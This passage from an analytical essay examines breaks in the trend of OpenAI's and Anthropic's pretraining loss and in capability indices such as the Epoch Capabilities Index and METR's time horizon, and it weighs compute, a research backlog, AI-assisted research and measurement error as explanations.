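Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. The loss began improving again with GPT-5.3. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

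The record supports what the employees said in 2024. The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08, while the move from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 lowered it by about 0.034. The disappointment was justified, but people were wrong to predict from it that pretraining would bring little further improvement. Raschka had disputed that prediction throughout 2025, arguing that pretraining was still improving and had merely become boring.

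GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the models OpenAI released later in 2025, so the level of about 0.90 was not a floor. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. The first part of the improvement in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI to the loss that GPT-4.5, a larger and more expensive model, had reached a year earlier.

### The two-segment fit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined lines to the record, excluding the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain put the break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

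The fall since February is about 0.12. The earlier models deviate from the first line by roughly 0.01 to 0.04, so the fall is at least three times as large as the largest of these deviations and is unlikely to be ordinary scatter. But the record has only 13 models, and some are closely related. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss and o3 is within 0.002 of them, which suggests that they share a base model or have nearly identical ones. In that case, the three points don't come from three independent training runs.

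The ratio of 7.1 is much less certain than the break. The old slope of 0.022 a year amounts to a fall of about 0.07 over the three and a quarter years before the break, which is less than the single step of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Drawing the old trend from GPT-4 to o3 instead gives a slope of about 0.004 a year and a fortyfold acceleration. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The difference between the slopes is more stable than their ratio, at 0.134 a year with the first choice of old trend and 0.152 with the second.

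### Could the break be a measurement error?

Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape was a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

Even a small test set could measure the 2026 fall in loss fairly precisely. If the set had only 10,000 tokens and the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average would be 2/√10,000, or 0.02, and the fall is six times that. Much of the error would also cancel when comparing two models, since every model predicts the same text. However, tokens from one codebase are not independent, so the true error would be larger than this calculation suggests.

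The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is a more serious concern. O'Shei (2026) explains in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that two equally capable models can have different losses if their vocabularies differ, because a longer token carries more information and is harder to predict. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with about twice the vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens covered 3% more text on average, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.94 with the new tokenizer. The flat stretch would then hide an improvement of about 0.03, more than a year's progress at METR's old rate.

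That would make the stall milder but would not remove the break. For a tokenizer change alone to produce the 2026 drop in loss, the new tokens would have to cover about 13% less text. Such a change would also lower the loss in a single step, whereas OpenAI's loss has fallen over several successive models.

Testing only on code is another weakness, because a developer that trained on more code, or on code more like its own, would lower its loss on this test by more than its loss on other text. Raschka gives the share of code in the training mixture as an example of the dull work that still brings gains. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly eases this concern. His estimate of how capability changes at a fixed loss was similar whether he measured the loss on code, web text or mixed training data. But he studied openly downloadable models, and OpenAI may have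 changed its mixture in ways that their developers did not.

Leaked test data could also lower the loss, but to account for the whole fall, models would need to have memorised about an eighth of the held-out code perfectly. Kaplan warned that developers can also shift the measured loss by changing how the learning rate decays at the end of training. While the learning rate is high, some of a model's progress doesn't show up in the loss, so if OpenAI changed when it measured its models, the curve could bend without any change in what they had learned.

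All of these could alter the slopes, but none is likely to explain most of the break, especially since Anthropic's loss, measured on different text, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. According to overfeed.news's summary, OpenAI also reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, which a measurement error would not cause.

### More compute

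Scaling up is the simplest explanation. If Karpathy was right that GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4, that increase lowered the loss by 0.034. GPT-6.2's loss is a further 0.115 lower. At the same rate, scaling alone would need roughly 3.4 more tenfold increases to produce that drop, or about 2,400 times the compute of GPT-4.5.

With the 3% tokenizer correction, the tenfold increase would have yielded about 0.061, and the same fall would need about 80 times the compute. That is still far more than any developer has disclosed, so more compute cannot be the main explanation unless GPT-4.5 improved unusually little for its compute. In that case, the training recipe must have been improved or repaired since.

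Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, adds that this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply in the thread points out that, because the disclosure covers only "most" models, the largest Claude models, which have the lowest loss, may have used more. The disclosure therefore shows that good models no longer need enormous runs, though the best models may still have used them.

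### A decision to spend elsewhere

OpenAI may have let pretraining stall because reinforcement learning offered larger gains. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss changed by 0.002, but their score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5, with its additional pretraining, scored 137. A manager looking at these numbers in early 2025 would have had little reason to pay for another giant pretraining run.

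This explains the flat part well, including why o1 and o3 improved enormously on practically the same loss and why GPT-5.2 had a higher loss than a model OpenAI had already built. It explains the break less well, because going back to pretraining should have given OpenAI the same poor return on compute as before. Something must also have made pretraining more productive by 2026.

### Repairs and a backlog of research

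In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that publicly available information explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, which gw calls practically common knowledge, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. Meanwhile, its researchers kept finding improvements that no large training run used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply these improvements in quick succession and scale up on computers it already had.

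The dates fit this explanation. Spud appeared close to the bend in METR's lines. Outside estimates suggest that a very large training run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 were long enough for one run, or for several that overlapped. gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

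Researchers call this mechanism an *overhang*, meaning progress that is available but unused. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes it in the context of a deliberate limit on loss. If developers keep discovering better methods but cannot use them in large models, a company that abandons the limit can catch up very quickly and return to something near its original trend. A company that cannot get its large runs to work would build up the same kind of backlog even if no limit were in place.

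Patel and Han found that better data and better models together made pretraining about 44 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a two-year backlog of improvements would make pretraining 3.5 times as efficient. If OpenAI also used ten times the compute of GPT-4.5, the combined effect would equal a 35-fold increase in compute. That would lower the loss by 0.053 at GPT-4.5's rate of return, or by 0.094 with the correction for the tokenizer. The loss actually fell by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2, so the backlog and the extra compute would explain between about half and four-fifths of the fall.

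This estimate is crude. Patel and Han's runs were small, and they compared models on benchmarks because comparing loss would be unfair when models are trained on different data. OpenAI's private methods may also have improved faster. Still, the estimate shows that the backlog is about the right size, and fixing a fault could account for some of the remainder. In the FlashAttention-3 experiments, rounding errors alone raised the loss by 0.2 in one run, and by 0.01 to 0.02 in another that looked healthy.

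Nobody has published what OpenAI repaired. If Chen's reported remarks and gw's account are right, it must have been something other than the torch.sum bug, which was gone by early 2025. OpenAI itself emphasizes new methods. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that the world could see "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027, which implies that OpenAI considers 2026 to have been such an avalanche.

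### AI-assisted research

The break also came as AI systems were starting to do much of the work of AI research. The best evidence on how much they help comes from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution probably caused most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

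Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit. He uses a model in which

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour, human or artificial. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If compute doubles too, twice the labour is enough. Accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to under 50%.

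Even METR's figure would not explain OpenAI's curve. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of research at OpenAI, and loss had responded in proportion, loss would have fallen by 0.044 a year instead of 0.022. At three times the pace, it would have fallen by 0.066, but the measured rate was 0.156. So AI help on this scale accounts for at most about a third of the increase in slope. It probably contributed even less to the first models after the break, because their training began in late 2025 or earlier, and the research behind them went back further, when AI agents were much less useful.

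AI assistance could matter more for future progress. It also overlaps with the backlog explanation, because agents can work through neglected ideas faster than a human team can, even if people thought of every idea.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published its own loss curve in reply. Its losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but the values can't be compared directly because the companies use different text and units. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) relays Kaplan's advice to compare only the shapes of the curves.

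| Claude model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

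The table follows Epoch AI in dating the release of Fable 5.2 to 9 November 2026, although 机器之心 puts it in September. 机器之心 also described the curve as dropping sharply in 2026, but the released models do not show this clearly. Their loss fell by about 0.017 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.026 a year from there to Mythos Preview. It fell by another 0.013 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, or about 0.022 a year. The sharp drop comes mainly from the internal models. Measured to the internal model of November, the rate since April is about 0.04 a year. But Anthropic dates released models by their release and internal models by when it had them. The internal model of August already had about the same loss as Fable 5.2, which was released about three months later by Epoch AI's date. Putting both kinds of model on one chart removes that delay at the right-hand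 end, which makes the curve look steeper than it is.

Techkoll reports that METR reached a similar view in an update to its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Comparing percentages gets around the difference in units, and the result is striking.

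| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, mid-2024 | GPT-4o, 0.904 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.279 |
| Best released model, November 2026 | 0.761, down 16% | 0.237, down 15% |
| Best internal model, November 2026 | 0.732, down 19% | 0.225, down 19% |

Over two and a half years the two companies lowered their losses by almost the same proportion, but at different times. By April 2026 Anthropic's loss was 10% lower, while OpenAI's, judging by METR's fitted line, had fallen by roughly half as much. OpenAI then made up the difference in seven months. This is the pattern we would expect if OpenAI were catching up, and it is hard to reconcile with a general limit on pretraining that lasted until the end of 2025. The similar overall reductions may be partly a coincidence, since the two kinds of text have different irreducible losses and a 15% reduction may be harder on one than on the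 other.

Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models over eight months had practically the same loss, but their capability scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. An analyst who had only the loss curve could have announced a plateau at Anthropic too.

### Why capability scores show no break

Even if pretraining sped up this much, capabilities did not speed up at the same time. METR found no break in early 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index.

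On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, while loss was flat. They gained about 27 points in the nineteen months from o3 to GPT-6.2, while loss fell by 0.141. Capability therefore rose faster when pretraining wasn't improving, at about 24 points a year, than when it was, at about 17. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic tested OpenAI's models only in their public configurations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast on the public index in 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

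METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a 5 December note, "Possible explanation for trend break discrepancies". Models differ in how well they predict text, which log-perplexity measures, and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to work through a problem before answering. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, and both indices let models write as much as they need. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI's models improved mostly in the second ability, and in 2026 much more in the first. Overall benchmark performance could then rise steadily even though progress in each ability sped up and slowed down at different times.

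METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as loss falls, which supports the hypothesis. A break in pretraining should be visible in tests that forbid or limit such reasoning, and recalculating a capability index with a fixed number of output tokens would check this directly. If the recalculated index also showed no acceleration in early 2026, the case for a measurement problem in OpenAI's loss would be stronger.

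The scores give some reason to run that check. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored ten points higher. At that rate, the drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 should have raised the score by about 50 points, even with no further progress in reasoning, but the score rose by about 27. One pair of models is a weak basis for estimating the rate, and a better base model may leave less for reasoning to add. The shortfall could also mean that the loss on OpenAI's code has improved more than general ability has.

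Kaplan's summary is that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper one. Progress can be rapid even while loss stays flat for a long time, as it was in the years before 2026. His rule doesn't imply that every fall in loss will raise capability at the same rate.

### Data that would separate the explanations

OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing the plot Raschka asked for, of loss against training compute. If GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 all lie on one smooth curve, the stall was a pause in scaling and ended when scaling resumed. If the 2026 models lie on a lower curve, the methods had improved. If GPT-4.5 lies above the curve extrapolated from smaller models of its generation, its training had gone wrong.

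Rerunning old recipes would be more conclusive. OpenAI would need to train four models, using the 2024 and 2026 recipes at both a small and a large scale. Patel and Han similarly combined recipes and datasets from different years, but their runs, at 10^19 operations, would not reveal a fault that appears only in large runs. OpenAI could use an intermediate size that is large enough to reproduce the fault but far cheaper to train than a flagship model.

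| Explanation | 2024 recipe at 2026 scale | 2026 recipe at 2024 scale | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute, or an end to the decision not to scale | Reaches the 2026 loss | Little better than the 2024 models | Records of how much compute went to each stage of training |
| Repaired fault | Falls short, but reaches much of the gain once patched | Little better if the fault appears only at scale | Large runs from before 2026 miss forecasts made from small ones |
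| Backlog of research | Falls short | Clearly better | Most of the ideas date from 2024 and 2025 |
| AI-assisted research | Falls short | Clearly better | Most of the ideas are recent, and agents found or tested them |
| Measurement error | Depends on the error | Depends on the error | The break shrinks on other text, or in bits per byte |

The two research explanations predict the same results for both reruns, so telling them apart requires knowing when and how the ideas were developed. OpenAI could remove one improvement at a time from the 2026 recipe, measure how much the loss rises, and look up when someone first proposed that improvement and who or what developed it. It presumably has the records, though publishing them would reveal far more to competitors than the loss curve did.

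At the new rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would fall from the internal model's 0.732 to 0.70 by about February 2027 and to 0.68 by about March, a range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. At the old rate, even 0.70 would take until the spring of 2028. Outsiders can also use the future losses to test what caused the faster fall. If the main cause was a backlog, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used its stored ideas, whereas if AI is speeding up research, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster. This test works only while laboratories are free to train, because the limits on loss that Pachocki proposed, if adopted, could flatten the curve again under either explanation.

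## Trend breaks in measures of the best models

Before OpenAI published its pretraining loss, outsiders judged whether AI progress was slowing mainly by measures of finished models, especially the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. Both began rising faster in 2024, and analysts disagree about what has happened since.

### How the index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the maximum. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, got around this by fitting one formula to many benchmarks at once:

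score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If α_b is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model two units more capable than that scores 88%, and one that is one unit less capable scores 27%.

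A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The original study had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so nothing in it forces capability to rise steadily over time.

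The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every α. Ho's group fixed the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one original unit is about 24 points. The ratio of two slopes is the same on both scales.

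A single number also doesn't show how developers' models differ. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models tended to do the reverse. Scores for older models are very uncertain, with an interval of 115 to 133 for the first GPT-4.

### The break of 2024

Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the record scores on the index from December 2021 to December 2025. The data covered 149 models, but the fit used only the 17 that set a record.

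| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

On the original scale, the two slopes are about 0.35 and 0.65 units a year. The fit statistics imply that two lines leave about 42% less squared error than one. This is good evidence of a bend, but weaker than it looks, because the program tried 5,000 possible break dates and the statistics treat the date as one ordinary parameter. Epoch did not test whether a smooth curve would fit as well as a sudden break.

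The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, but the first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, after the end of the interval for the break. The fitting method may explain the mismatch. The two fitted lines have to meet, so if reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, the lines would meet before the jump. With a jump of 3 points and a slope that rises by 7 points a year, they would meet about five months too early, which is roughly the gap between April and September. Another Epoch AI analysis supports the usual explanation. Since September 2024, the record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

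METR's *time horizon* sped up in the same year. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits each model's chance of success on a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes and o3 one of about 91. Epoch found that the horizon's growth rate rose by 40% in October 2024.

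The speedup may not extend to all kinds of work. In a further study, Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. A fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to conclude much.

### One record, several developers

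In November 2026 nostalgebraist separated the record by developer and found that the 2024 break came mostly from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up that year. Their break came in late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

Epoch's scores allow a rough check. The slopes below come from the first and last model of each period.

| Developer | Period | Points a year |
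|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 15.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 13.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | about 25 |

The pattern matches nostalgebraist's, although OpenAI's speedup looks larger here, partly because GPT-3.5's score is uncertain. The last row is approximate because Epoch has changed its method since the earlier scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change meant to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

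A combined record can hide a stall at one developer. Suppose one company leads another by 5 points, both improve by 15 points a year, and the leader then stops improving. The record stays flat for four months until the second company catches up, then climbs at the old rate. Four months without a new high is normal, so someone looking only at the record would not notice that the leader had stalled.

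In a similar case in 2025, OpenAI's best score barely rose from August to mid-November, but then Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a much higher record, and progress over the whole period looked healthy. Three months is too short a period to call a stall, but OpenAI's pretraining loss was also flat at the time.

The record can also understate progress. Anthropic gained 7.4 points in under eight months between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, but raised the record by only 0.8 points because it was catching up with GPT-4.

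Many people credit Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI agents that help with research. But nostalgebraist points out that nobody explained OpenAI's similar break that way, because agents in 2024 were not good enough, and suggests that Anthropic's break may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. In that case Anthropic has moved once to a faster pace, whereas AI research assistance should keep increasing the pace as the assistants improve. Both breaks look like a change from one straight line to another, which slightly favours nostalgebraist's explanation, but a year of noisy scores is too little data to distinguish a straight line from a gentle upward curve.

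### Mythos Preview and the choice of date

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to an unofficial guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. In April 2026 Anthropic used it to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's earlier trend. The estimated size of the speedup depended heavily on when it was assumed to have begun.

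| Date of the break | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Release of Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Most of the difference arises because the same gain is spread over a different length of time. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend fitted to its earlier models. If progress sped up when Opus 4.5 came out, 134 days earlier, those 5.8 points add about 16 points a year to the slope. If it sped up when Opus 4.6 came out, 61 days earlier, they add about 35. Anthropic re-estimated both lines for each date, and its results for the two dates differ even more.

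Moving the break even closer to Mythos Preview would make the ratio arbitrarily large. In the limit, the data show a jump but give no evidence about the slope. A jump is plausible because Mythos belongs to a new, larger family of models, and a company can move to a larger size without doing research any faster. Anthropic's next Opus model, Opus 4.7, scored only about 1 point above the old trend. An analyst that spring could have reported steady progress from the Opus models alone or a fourfold acceleration from the record scores alone.

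### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence from later models is better. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to unreleased models and internal data, and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. This finding rests partly on Anthropic's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

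The second range is more informative because the interval leaves out uncertainty about the method. There is hardly any acceleration at the low end of the second range, but every estimate in it is above 1, so none of METR's choices implies a slowdown over the past year.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. nostalgebraist's account would explain the drop more simply. If only Anthropic sped up in late 2025, adding companies that had sped up earlier would make the change look smaller.

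The result depends heavily on unreleased internal models. Adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and thought that its trend lines framed the data too strongly. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the faster slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview existed, to allow time for it to help researchers, the ratio is 1.69. Two of the internal models also have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of one pretrained model. In that case the chart has fewer independent points than it seems to have, and METR's interval may be too narrow.

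These objections make the estimated acceleration smaller and less certain, but they don't eliminate it. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate, though noise could explain some of the pattern.

The cause of the speedup is harder to check, partly because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot settle METR's disagreement with Tadepalli over how much of the speedup AI caused.

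Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the speedup occurred even if AI has not added much research labour. In that case, either each unit of research effort is producing more progress than before, or hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster. Any of these would be evidence against a general limit on AI progress in 2026.

### The case for levelling off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) made the best-developed statistical case for an approaching plateau. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019. Ge and colleagues took the 15 leading models in METR's data, the latest from November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. The fitted curve was steepest at its inflection point, 6 June 2025, so growth had already begun to slow.

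A sigmoid is almost impossible to tell from an exponential early on. When it has reached a twentieth of its ceiling, it is only about 5% below the exponential it initially followed. The estimated ceiling therefore depends on the most recent points, as it did in the reinforcement learning runs.

Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison favours the sigmoid, which has three adjustable numbers while the exponential has two. Ge's group also fitted the sigmoid by minimising errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which treats a doubling from 5 to 10 minutes like one from 80 to 160. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models dominate the result. Missing a horizon of 160 minutes by 10% adds as much squared error as estimating 21 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5. Ge's group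 acknowledges that the comparison is not rigorous and that it measures fit only on data used for fitting.

It also offers a reason to expect levelling off. In its second model, the horizon is

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where "base" and "reasoning" each follow their own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. When several technologies multiply one another, each can take off as the last one fades, and the total looks exponential until the last technology in line matures. The fit put the inflection for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress should then level off.

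The first half of this argument describes OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 rather well. But OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in 2026, so the base technology had not matured.

Later data contradict the simple sigmoid more directly. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Horizons were about 100 minutes in June 2025, so an inflection then implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the original data, had a horizon of 289 minutes. That alone was weak evidence, because the interval ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes. But a comparison by Lewis (2026) in *General capability* implies that the next Opus model, released four days before the date on the preprint, more than doubled its predecessor's horizon.

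The two-part model survives longer, because it departs from METR's exponential only after about July 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November, more than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. This was about 20 points above the record of a year before. Ho's group had found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly

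h = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on the original scale. If this still holds, horizons could not have levelled off while the index rose so fast. No sign of the predicted plateau had appeared four months after the curves were due to separate, though four months is not long and a later plateau remains possible.

Other sceptics accept that benchmark scores are rising but doubt that they reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from the index with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure still grew from June to October, but much more slowly than the projections. This is evidence that benchmarks exaggerate progress, not that progress has stopped. Projecting horizons far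 beyond the measured range is risky in any case.

### Ceilings in the task suite

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. Suppose a suite's 20 longest tasks each take a person eight hours, and halving a task's length multiplies a model's odds of success by 1.8. A model with a true horizon of 16 hours would solve about 13 of the 20, and one with a horizon of 32 hours about 15. Chance alone moves a model's score by about two tasks, so the results could easily fail to show a doubling of the horizon.

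Faulty tasks make this worse. If four of the 20 are impossible because of errors in their instructions or grading, even a perfect model can solve only 16, or 80%. Applied to these tasks alone, the formula would give that model a horizon of about 41 hours. As models improved, their horizons would approach 41 hours and stay there, which would look like a capability plateau.

METR's figures show early signs of the first problem. The upper end of the interval for o3's horizon was 3.6 times the lower end. For Opus 4.5 it was 11 times, because few tasks were long enough to show where the model began to fail. METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones in early 2026, but in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were "getting harder to measure". METR also notes that scores on the benchmarks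 behind Anthropic's index are getting closer to the maximum.

The Epoch index delays saturation by adding harder benchmarks. Small errors matter a lot on an old benchmark near its ceiling, because going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 98%. Ho's group also warned that its difficulty estimates are probably too high for the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well yet.

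An analyst can check whether a test has a ceiling by looking at which tasks models fail. If models from different developers all fail the same few tasks, and skilled people cannot complete them either, the test can probably no longer measure improvement.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. But the doubling time would be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. Their faster times would make the hardest tasks look too short, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and growth would seem slower than it was.

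### Whether the units are equal

Lewis objects more fundamentally that no measure of AI capability has the kind of scale needed to say that progress has slowed. On such a scale, each unit would represent the same amount of improvement at every point, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. A higher score probably indicates a better model, but nothing establishes how much better.

In the Epoch index, the size of each step depends on the curve σ, which makes a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. The index uses the same curve shape for every benchmark, though other curves fit the scores about as well. Lewis concedes that switching curves would barely change the overall picture. He worries more that people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, real progress could slow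 while the index kept rising in a straight line. The formula can detect this only if all benchmarks share the same curve shape. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

In 2024, when the record score was about 127, its rate of increase rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. If a point above 127 represents only about half as much improvement as a point below it, progress did not speed up. The trend in METR's time horizon also broke that year, but Lewis thinks the same distortion could affect both measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a speedup than it seems.

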